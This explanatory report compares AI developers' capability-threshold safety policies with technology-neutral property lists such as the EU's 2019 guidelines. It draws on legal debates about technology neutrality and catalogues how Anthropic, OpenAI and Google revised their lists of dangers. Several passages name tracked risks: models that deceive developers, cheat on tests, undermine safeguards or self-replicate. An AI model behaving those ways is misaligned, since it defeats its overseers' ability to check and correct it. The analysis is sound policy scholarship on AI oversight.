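# How AI capability thresholds and technology-neutral property lists hold up as AI changes

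## Threshold policies, property lists and the changes in AI since 2019

Threshold policies and property lists are the two main kinds of text written to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe. In a threshold policy, an AI developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and publishes what it will do when a model reaches them. In a property list, a government, an international organisation or a group of experts sets out qualities that every AI system should have, such as robustness, transparency and fairness. Most property lists are technology-neutral, meaning that their wording does not depend on how a system is built.

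Property lists came before threshold policies. An expert group working for the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a similar list the next month. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first threshold policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish similar safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Only nine of these policies contain capability thresholds, so the other three are not, strictly speaking, threshold policies.

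Developers often rewrite threshold policies. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The seven requirements in the European guidelines have not changed since the expert group wrote them. This difference does not by itself show that property lists last better. A text can also survive because nobody uses it, and a developer may rewrite a policy to keep it working, to fix a mistake or to weaken its own commitments. To tell these cases apart, we need to look at the parts of each kind of text separately, because they become outdated at different speeds.

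### The five parts of a threshold policy

A threshold policy combines an area of risk, a threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision. The short entry on hacking in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has all five.

The field is cyber attack, which covers the risk that a model helps someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack. Google chose its fields by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It defines the threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", without numbers, as the point at which a model gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model, compared with a world without generative AI.

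To check whether a model is near that point, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before the model's first external release. Its testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker's system would probably have. They also set an alert threshold a little below the real one, so that a model does not cross the real threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing.

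Google recommends "Security level 2+" to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. This level is a baseline from the research institute RAND, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state hackers. Google's options for safeguards against misuse are training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, checking who the users are, and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals). Google leaves the exact choice open until a model reaches the threshold.

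A governance body inside Google then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with the help of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is low enough. Google releases the model to outsiders only if the body finds the risk acceptable. The wording leaves Google a fair amount of discretion. For hacking, the misuse safeguards are required for external release but not for internal use or further development. Google may settle for a different level of security if it judges that level adequate. The governance body may also count the added risk from a release as low if equally capable rival models with few safeguards are already public.

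Other developers specify the same parts with varying precision. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policies differ most on the decision. *Common Elements* finds safeguards on deployment in all twelve policies, but conditions for halting a model's development in only eight.

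Parts of this structure have since passed into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets each developer decide where to set them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, includes Californian law, EU law and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that grew out of company policies.

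### The three parts of a property list

The voluntary 2019 European guidelines use the other design, a property list. A group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission in 2018 wrote the text, which contains a definition of AI, the properties, and a checklist.

The group defined AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, that people design to pursue a complex goal. Such a system takes in data about its surroundings, interprets the data and decides on the best action. It may follow hand-written rules or learn from examples. No requirement applies to a system outside this definition, so a change in technology can undermine the definition more easily than any other part.

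The properties are the seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

None of these words refers to a method of building AI. The group split each one into narrower topics. Technical robustness, for instance, covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, and reproducible results.

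The checklist turns the properties into questions that a team can answer about its system. The group issued a trial version with the guidelines and a revised one in July 2020. Under robustness, a team has to say whether it has assessed the kinds of attack to which its system might be vulnerable. Other property lists rely on technical standards, which attach test procedures to terms such as "robustness".

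The requirements in a property list apply from the day a system goes into use, and they are the same for a tool that sorts job applications as for a model that can write software. A threshold policy requires little until a model comes near a threshold, and then it may require a great deal. Outside bodies write property lists for everyone who builds or uses AI, whereas a developer writes its threshold policy for itself and can amend it by its own procedure.

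Threshold policies and property lists both combine broad terms with details that go out of date sooner. Terms such as "severe harm from cyber attacks" and "robustness" can remain useful through several generations of models, but a set of test questions or a checklist written for one kind of system probably can't.

### How AI changed between 2019 and 2026

A paradigm shift here means a change in how developers build AI systems or how people use them that alters what the systems can do or how people can test them. There have been four such shifts since the European guidelines came out.

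| Date | State of AI | What changed for a rule-writer |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Task-specific machine learning: each model learns one job, such as scoring loan applications or reading X-rays. | The starting point: a rule could attach to a purpose that everyone knew in advance. |
| 2020 to 2022 | General-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could translate, summarise and answer questions from a written prompt, and ChatGPT (November 2022) put such a model in the hands of the public. | The developer could no longer list the uses, so a rule had to attach to what the model was able to do. |
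| September 2024 | Reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-preview works through a long chain of intermediate steps, and more computation at the time of use improves its answers. | The size of the training run became a poorer guide to ability, and a test result came to depend on how long the model could think. |
| 2025 | Agents: models with access to tools, such as a web browser, carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. | A rule had to cover what a system does with its tools and permissions as well as what it writes. |
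| 2026 | AI does much of the work of AI research. | Risk could arise inside the developer's own company before any release, and new models could arrive faster than revisions of the rule. |

The dates mark when each change became hard to ignore. The earlier state continued alongside the new one after every shift. Banks, for example, still score loans with task-specific models. A general rule about AI therefore now has to suit everything in the table.

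Within months, reasoning models and agents had affected how rules were written. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it said it was releasing models more often because advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training", and that it needed automated tests to keep up. It also added agents to the scope of its testing, including significant ones that only its own staff use, if they substantially extend what AI can do.

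The evidence for the 2026 shift is newer and comes largely from one company. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine its internal data over about eleven weeks and to interview its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from the greater use of AI in research and development, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic supplied the data, and well-specified tasks are only part of research, so the figures do not show that AI research in general has doubled its pace. Anthropic went further in a stock-market filing of 10 November, declaring that it had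 met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this declaration on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

### Reach, guidance and force

Three tests show whether a text has held up through these shifts. The first is reach, or whether the text still applies to the new kind of system. The second is guidance, or whether a reader can still learn from it what to do. The third is force, or whether it still constrains the developer or agency that should follow it.

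A text can pass one test and fail another, as OpenAI's treatment of hacking shows. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The threshold did well on reach, because nobody had to stretch the old wording to cover the new model.

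OpenAI's 2025 framework gave almost no guidance on what would allow the company to resume development after a halt. In the safeguards column, OpenAI wrote that further development should halt until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not specified any, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

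The same episode raises the question of how binding the instruction to halt development is. OpenAI paused some training and much of its work on Astra, which fell short of a halt. However, the instruction strictly applies only to models that have reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule that level out.

A policy can also become less binding as it becomes more detailed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 version, Anthropic sets out fuller recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The earlier commitment may have been less binding than it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the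 policy and that the old version was easy to mistake for a binding promise.

A developer's conduct is weak evidence on this test, because a developer can be more careful than its policy requires. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step. Unless the policy required it, the delay is evidence of the company's caution and only weak evidence about the force of the policy's text.

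Property lists extend easily to new kinds of AI, since "robustness" applies to anything that can break. It is less clear whether the word helps an engineer who has to make an agent robust.

### Why authors revise

Counting revisions says little without the reasons for them. Those reasons fall under five causes.

- The technology changed. OpenAI's 2025 appeal to reasoning models and agents belongs here.
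- The author corrected its understanding of the threat. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on other computers as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for them.
- The measurement proved immature. In the same revision Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold, on the ground that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.
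- Competition or politics intervened. Anthropic explains its 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem: if a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI has had a clause since 2025 that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
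- A law required it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices match Californian and European requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the document is called, has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had taken the closely related field of persuasion out of its own framework a year earlier.

Sorting real changes under these headings takes some judgement, partly because one revision can have several causes. Anthropic blames competition for its 2026 rewrite, but it also writes in an appendix that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". That problem comes from the difficulty of specifying controls in advance, and would exist even if Anthropic had no rivals. The stated reasons also come from the companies making the changes, and a company that wants to loosen its own requirements will find it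 more comfortable to report a better understanding of the threat than to admit to commercial pressure. When a developer weakens a threshold and calls the change a correction, the claim therefore needs support from evidence about the threat itself.

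## The case for and against technology-neutral rules

Property lists leave out how a system is built to avoid constant revision. Legislators had already tried the same approach for decades in telecommunications, copyright and surveillance law, and legal scholars have studied how well it worked.

### What people mean by neutrality

People call for technology-neutral rules for different reasons. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that they use the term in "divergent senses". Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, lists the three aims that Reed found behind it: making a rule last, treating online and offline conduct alike, and encouraging people to develop and adopt the technology. The legal blog post *Applying the Fourth Amendment to the Internet, Part I* argues for the second aim, saying that the American constitutional limits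 on police searches should play the same role on the internet as in the physical world.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality mainly as advice to legislators to keep specific technologies out of a statute, as long as the statute stays both durable and clear enough for people to know what it requires. Durability and clarity can conflict, so neutrality in this sense is a matter of degree. For Koops, the right balance depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation.

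The aim of making a rule last is ambiguous. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) distinguishes rules that last because they extend to new systems, which favours a wide scope, from rules that last because they do not impede innovation, which favours a narrow one. Both ideas appeared in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", so that it would keep up with a fast-moving field. France, Germany and Italy used neutrality to oppose special duties for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

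American copyright owners have also used technology neutrality selectively, according to a blog post from Duke University Libraries. They invoked it against a university that gave students electronic course readings. When neutrality seemed to favour a new television service, an advocate for their side argued that the law should presume each new technology illegal until legislators had examined it.

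AI property lists are worded broadly so that they can also apply to later systems, but this doesn't guarantee that they treat all methods equally well. Ojanen points out that requiring AI to be explainable may conflict with strict neutrality, because what the requirement involves can depend on the algorithm.

### The argument and its premises

The usual argument for technology-neutral rules is that technology changes faster than law, and that a rule that names a technology stops working when people move on to another one. On this view, legislators should write rules about effects or qualities, which matter whatever the technology.

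The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which treats wire and radio communications differently, is a good example for defenders of technology-neutral rules. Officials who wanted to change the law said that almost all long-distance calls went through the air when Congress passed it. By 2006, according to a news report that Ohm cites, 99% of the world's long-distance communications travelled through fibre-optic cable. An American spy agency that wanted to listen to a foreigner abroad faced almost no procedural hurdles if the call went by satellite, but significant ones if it went by cable. There was no good reason for this difference, and Congress removed it for foreign targets in 2008.

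Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that neutral wording doesn't save legislatures the work of revising laws, though he accepts that technology changes faster than law. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet copyright law has gone through what Greenberg calls "countless revisions". He thinks neutral wording makes legislators believe a law needs no updating, so they correct it piecemeal instead of rethinking it.

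*Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016), a reply to Greenberg, argues that if industries keep obtaining amendments, Congress can't be very convinced that the law doesn't need them. Linford also doubts that more frequent amendments would help, because the existing ones are so narrow that they give almost no guidance about the next technology.

The premise is also weaker for rules that can be revised quickly. Linford agrees with Greenberg that an administrative agency at its worst might be faster than Congress at its best. A company can rewrite its own policy faster still. Anthropic's, for example, went through nine versions in under three years. Slow revision is a good reason to write a statute or an international recommendation in neutral terms, but a much weaker reason to do so for a developer's policy.

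**A rule that names a technology can stop working, or work badly, when that technology is replaced.** The 1978 surveillance law still applied to cable calls, with results that officials said Congress had never intended. Courts can sometimes apply the old wording to a new technology. In a case Leenes describes, the Dutch Supreme Court decided that a provision on property covered electricity. It reasoned that the provision existed to protect an owner's assets, and that electricity resembles other assets because people can control, transfer and accumulate it.

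Ohm thinks it can even be useful for a rule to expire. A law that names a technology runs out when the technology changes, and the government then has to go back to Congress for new powers. He calls this effect a "technology sunset." It gives legislators a say when circumstances have changed, rather than on an arbitrary date.

Ohm's argument works for surveillance because an agency needs legal authority to spy and must stop when that authority expires. When a safety duty expires, the company can carry on without it. For example, a company with a duty to test chatbots could sell agents untested if the duty didn't cover them. A technology sunset would protect the public from dangerous AI only if developers needed permission to proceed.

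Neutral rules also tend to cover too much. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build their systems so that the police could wiretap them. The hearings were almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but the law's wording was neutral. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband internet and internet telephone services, over the objections of libraries and universities. Supporters could say that the law had adapted as it should, but Ohm objects that Congress had never studied whether the internet should be subject to the same duty.

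The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offers a useful way to see how much neutral drafting can achieve. Ojanen summarises her list of the problems that new technology causes for law:

- a need for new laws to ban, restrict or encourage the technology
- uncertainty about how existing laws apply to it
- rules that cover too much or too little
- rules that have become obsolete

Neutral wording helps most in keeping rules from becoming obsolete or covering too little. It can't supply a policy that nobody has thought of yet, and it can make uncertainty and overly broad coverage worse.

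A rule that names effects or qualities instead of a technology can still depend on an assumption about technology, which weakens the case for writing rules this way. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, sorted AI systems by use, such as education or law enforcement, and set stricter requirements for the riskier uses. These categories named no technical method, but they assumed that each system's purpose could be identified in advance.

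Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that this assumption had failed. A single model could help with a medical diagnosis, write a story and produce software, so it belonged to several risk levels at once. Schrepel concludes that flexible interpretation could not have saved the original scheme. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which he thinks was possible only because the Act was still a draft.

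Schrepel probably overstates the change when he says the new chapter replaced the Act's architecture. The final Act still sorts systems by use and adds duties for general-purpose models as an extra layer. That layer was necessary, though, and Ojanen, who is more sympathetic to neutrality, also concludes that the Act would have been severely outdated without it. He thinks the broad definition of AI and the chapter on general-purpose models both made the Act more durable by widening its scope.

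Defenders of neutrality also argue that similar technologies deserve similar treatment, which doesn't depend on how fast technology changes. Ohm agrees, but adds that different technologies deserve different treatment, so somebody has to compare them. His example is border searches of travellers' laptops. Civil liberties groups argued that a laptop holds so much personal information that it is more like a home than a pad of paper. Nathan Sales, a law professor, argued from neutrality that laptops and paper should get the same treatment. Ohm thinks the comparison of privacy risks should settle the matter and that an appeal to neutrality adds nothing to it. Similarly, people who write a property list that covers both a tool for sorting job applications and an agent that can write software still have to show that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

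### Aereo and the Copyright Act

A dispute over television under the Copyright Act of 1976 shows what a technology-neutral statute can settle by its wording and what it leaves to the courts. The Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right to perform their works in public. Performing a work includes playing it "by means of any device or process", and the transmit clause extends public performance to transmissions sent to the public. According to a congressional report, the right covered devices "not yet in use or even invented".

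The company Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. Cable companies that retransmit broadcasts have to pay a fee set by the government. Aereo tried to avoid copyright liability by using a separate tiny antenna for each subscriber. A single large antenna would have been simpler, but separate ones let Aereo argue that each transmission was private, from one antenna to one viewer. The broadcasters sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 2014.

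The Act's wording clearly covered internet television as a device or process. But it didn't specify whether Aereo or the subscriber was "performing" the programme, or whether thousands of separate transmissions of the same programme counted as a transmission to the public.

Linford explains that the justices disagreed because the majority looked at what Aereo's system did for its users, while the dissent looked at how it worked. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that Aereo infringed the right of public performance because it had the same "commercial objectives" as a cable company and gave viewers practically the same experience. In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that the subscriber, not Aereo, was performing, because each subscriber had an assigned antenna and chose what to watch.

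The statute didn't specify which of these perspectives the justices should take. Greenberg argues that Congress probably wanted courts to look at the output of a technology but never wrote this down. The Act was therefore broad enough to reach new technology but gave poor guidance on how it applied. A lawyer advising Aereo before the ruling would have had reasonable arguments for either outcome.

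Greenberg proposes a mixture of neutral and specific rules that he calls "technological discrimination". Congress would list categories of technology, such as devices for recording video, and copyright would cover anything substantively equivalent to them. An agency would decide whether a new technology fits a listed category. If it didn't, its maker could usually use copyrighted works for a fee that the agency sets.

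Linford replies that listing specific technologies would multiply the unclear cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park is unclear about ambulances and baby strollers. A ban on skateboards looks clearer, but it is unclear about Segways. Courts would have to compare each invention with several categories and still decide whether to look at its mechanism or its output. Specific wording therefore still requires interpretation, although it may force legislators to return to the subject more often.

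### Rules, standards and who bears the cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) explains this trade-off in economic terms. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. They differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a rule. Under a standard, drivers have to guess what counts as excessive, and a court decides afterwards. A rule is usually better when many similar cases arise, because lawmakers do the work once for all of them, while a standard suits cases that are rare and different from one another.

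When technology changes quickly, specific rules take more work to maintain because regulators have to rewrite them for each new generation. A standard such as "AI systems should be robust" avoids this repeated work, but everyone who builds or buys a system then has to work out what robustness requires. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, note that this is especially hard for small companies. A company can easily understand a rule that tells it to install a certain component, but if the rule states only the result, the company may have to guess which technology would achieve it. Some regulators therefore add examples of acceptable technologies to a neutral rule.

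This burden can also be an advantage. *Is Goal-Based Regulation Consistent with the Rule of Law?* (2010) sets out the argument that businesses understand their own problems better than anyone else, so they should decide how to meet a goal. This is plausible for a large AI developer with its own safety researchers, but much less so for a small firm that buys a hiring tool and cannot inspect it.

Neutral rules can be precise. An emissions trading system, which Ojanen gives as a typical neutral regulation, puts a price on carbon emissions without prescribing how factories cut them. Factory operators can still work out what they owe because emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Robustness and fairness have no such agreed unit. The vagueness of AI property lists therefore comes less from their neutrality than from the lack of accepted measurements.

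The blog post *Distinguishing law and scientific change* (2006) distinguishes rules that state a goal and let people choose how to reach it from rules that also leave the interpreter to decide a scientific question. Under a ban on anything that harms the environment, for example, the interpreter must decide whether a substance counts as harmful because some people think it contributes to global warming. A demand that AI be robust leaves engineers to choose a method and to decide what would count as evidence that it worked.

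In practice, legislators usually leave the missing detail to someone else. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and European standards organisations are supposed to turn these words into technical requirements. Ojanen worries that industry dominates these organisations and that they make value judgements with little public oversight. Hildebrandt (2013) and a co-author argue that neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for its effects. Koops proposes combining abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. This seems the most practical approach, but the concrete rules would still need revising even when the abstract ones are neutral.

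### Capability thresholds are also neutral

It is tempting to think of property lists as neutral and threshold policies as technology-specific. However, a capability threshold is also neutral about how a model is built. Google's threshold for hacking depends on how much a model helps attackers. The number of parameters, the training method and the amount of computing power don't come into it. A model trained by some method nobody has invented yet would reach the threshold in the same way as a current one. This fits the usual meaning of neutrality, which is to regulate what a technology does rather than the technology itself. (Compute thresholds are different, because they depend on how developers train a model.)

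Other parts of a threshold policy also reflect the time when it was written. The list of dangers covers only those its writers thought of and considered serious enough, so a model can be dangerous in a way that no threshold covers. The tests suit particular kinds of system. For example, a set of written questions may show what a chatbot knows about hacking but not what an agent can do with a web browser and several hours. Safeguards become outdated in the same way. Refusal training works on a model that receives requests from people but may do little when one agent gives instructions to another.

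A threshold can also contain a date. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that the threshold doesn't rise each time the public gets a better model. But the comparison gets harder to make as fewer novices work with only the tools of 2021.

Property lists cover more than capability thresholds do, mainly because they don't name specific dangers. "Robustness" can apply to a failure that nobody foresaw, whereas a threshold for hacking can't apply to a model that manipulates its users. But a developer can't tell from the word "robustness" which failures matter most or when to stop.

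In Kaplow's terms, most capability thresholds are standards too. Google has to decide what counts as "sufficient uplift" and severe harm when it assesses a model, much as the Supreme Court had to decide what counted as a public performance. But Google's governance body is judging Google's own product, whereas the court had no stake in Aereo's business. A numerical threshold would leave less room for a convenient interpretation, but it would need better measurements than developers have. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin because it lacked such measurements.

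## How three developers rewrote their lists of dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold can be neutral about how a model is built and still need rewriting, because its authors may have picked the wrong danger or set the level badly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI laboratory, have each changed which dangers they list and how they define them. Their policies have these dates:

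- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with version 1.0 on 19 September 2023. Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024, 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and 2.2 on 14 May 2025. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic amended it on 2 April (3.1), 29 April (3.2), 26 May (3.3) and 8 July (3.4).
- OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025.
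- Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. In late July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as the newest version.

Many revisions did not change the list of dangerous capabilities. Only four of Anthropic's eight did, not counting changes to the threshold for automated AI research. Among the others, version 2.2 dealt with which insiders Anthropic's security had to stop, and version 3.2 dealt with outside review of its risk reports.

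The table lists the main changes to the dangers and their definitions, again excluding automated AI research. "Threat" means the developer changed its view of the danger, "measurement" means it could not yet test for the danger or analyse it well enough, and "technology" means AI itself had changed. "Inferred" means the developer did not state this reason.

| Date | Policy | Change | Main cause |
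|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Threat |
| Feb 2025 | Google 2.0 | Autonomy removed, two levels for deceptive models added | Threat, partly technology |
| Feb 2025 | Google 2.0 | Biological weapons widened to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones | Threat (inferred) |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold added for helping state weapons programmes | Threat (inferred) |
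| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion removed | Threat |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a research list | Measurement |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Self-replication and long-range autonomy moved to the research list | Measurement |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Cheating on tests and undermining safeguards added to the research list | Technology (inferred) |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Low and Medium levels dropped | None of the five causes |
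| Sep 2025 | Google 3.0 | Harmful manipulation added | Threat |
| Sep 2025 | Google 3.0 | Two hacking levels reduced to one | Threat |
| Sep 2025 | Google 3.0 | Levels for misaligned models marked as illustrative | Measurement (inferred) |
| 2026 | Anthropic 3 | Threshold added for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Technology (inferred) |
| 2026 | Anthropic 3 | Weapons narrowed to chemical and biological ones | No reason in the changelog |
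| 2026 | Anthropic 3 | Hacking dropped from the watch list | No reason in the changelog |
| Apr 2026 | Google 3.1 | Lower, "tracked" level added for weapons | Threat |
| Apr 2026 | Google 3.1 | Misalignment merged with machine-learning research | Technology |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Threat |

By this count, three of the eighteen changes followed from a paradigm shift, and a fourth partly did. Nine, including that fourth one, came mainly from a new view of the threat. Splitting the changes differently would give other totals, but technology would probably still account for a small share.

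The three changes due to technology all concern models that might deceive their developers or work against them. No developer reported having to rewrite a weapons or hacking threshold because its wording didn't cover reasoning models or agents. This supports the view that capability thresholds continue to apply as AI changes. It is not much evidence about whether the thresholds were right in the first place, and many of the other changes corrected a first attempt.

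### Self-replication

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A model that reached it would have needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant to stop determined misuse and theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic later explained that this was "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that the tasks it had named for testing the ability were also placeholders.

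By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that a model with this level of ability would not be dangerous enough to justify the expense of ASL-3 protections, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. In the 2025 text, Anthropic defined the checkpoint as the ability to carry out a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. When a model reached it, Anthropic would publish an update and start testing for the full threshold on automated AI research, which it had also added in the 2024 revision. It would also "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, whereas the old threshold had made the ASL-3 protections compulsory.

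The other two developers' decisions offer some evidence on whether this was a correction or a retreat. Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Google removed it nine months later. It explained in a footnote that its analysis of how people might misuse such a model called for no special restrictions on deployment and only a modest level of security. It covered most of the remaining risk in a new section on deceptive models. In April 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication to a research list because it did not think its account of the threat was mature enough.

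So within about six months all three developers had stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. That makes it more plausible that Anthropic's first threshold was a mistake. But the three judgements were not independent, because the companies read one another's policies, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. All three also benefit from having fewer triggers. None of their policies includes the analysis an outsider would need to check the conclusion.

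The policies still partly address the danger of a model copying itself. All three developers now have thresholds for automated AI research, and they treat a model that acts against its developer as a separate problem. A model that copies itself is worrying largely because of what it would do next, so it makes some sense to write thresholds for those later steps. But a model could then become able to spread without reaching any threshold, and the developer would have to notice this through its other tests.

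### How OpenAI chooses its dangers

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite introduced explicit criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Tracking a capability means testing for it before each release that the framework covers and preparing safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
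- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe, under a definition that counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage
- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools available without frontier AI, such as those of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that nobody has a feasible way to repair it

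OpenAI based its criteria partly on a framework that Meta had published shortly before. OpenAI's research list includes several dangers that fail one or more of the criteria. The company promises to study the dangers on this list and develop tests for them, but it does not set High and Critical thresholds for any of them.

The criteria improve on a bare list because they make OpenAI's choices easier to criticise. But measurability is an awkward requirement because it depends on the state of testing, and a danger can be likely and severe even if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is close to an example. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks would probably be much more severe than radiological ones, but it moved both to the research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its other reason concerned the threat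 itself, since an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply.

The same revision removed the two lowest of OpenAI's four levels, Low and Medium, which OpenAI said "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. That left High, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, for those that create an unprecedented kind of threat. None of the five causes of revision fits this change, which removed labels that nobody was using to make decisions. Outsiders did lose a little information, because a rise from Low to Medium could have shown them that a model was getting closer to a threshold.

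A year later, Google added a lower level of its own. A model reaches a Tracked Capability Level when it might contribute to "significant" harm, which is less than the severe harm covered by Google's critical levels. For weapons, this means the model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack with significant but not severe harm. Google added the tracked levels to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an April 2026 note in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

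Google's new level has consequences that OpenAI's old ones apparently lacked. Once a model reaches it, Google has to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and find that risk acceptable before an external release. Google requires a full safety case only at the critical levels. The new level also differs from an alert threshold, which only warns that a critical level may be near. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the tracked levels as an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The boundary between the tracked and critical levels depends on such judgement, because Google gives no figure for "significant" or "severe" harm and its own staff have to decide which of the two a model might cause.

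### Persuasion at OpenAI, manipulation at Google

OpenAI's beta framework tracked persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the framework and did not move it to the research list. The company would instead address the risk through its published rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

One reason OpenAI gave was that many of the problems around AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as industry standards and state laws on labelling the origin of content. The other was that persuasion did not fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm.

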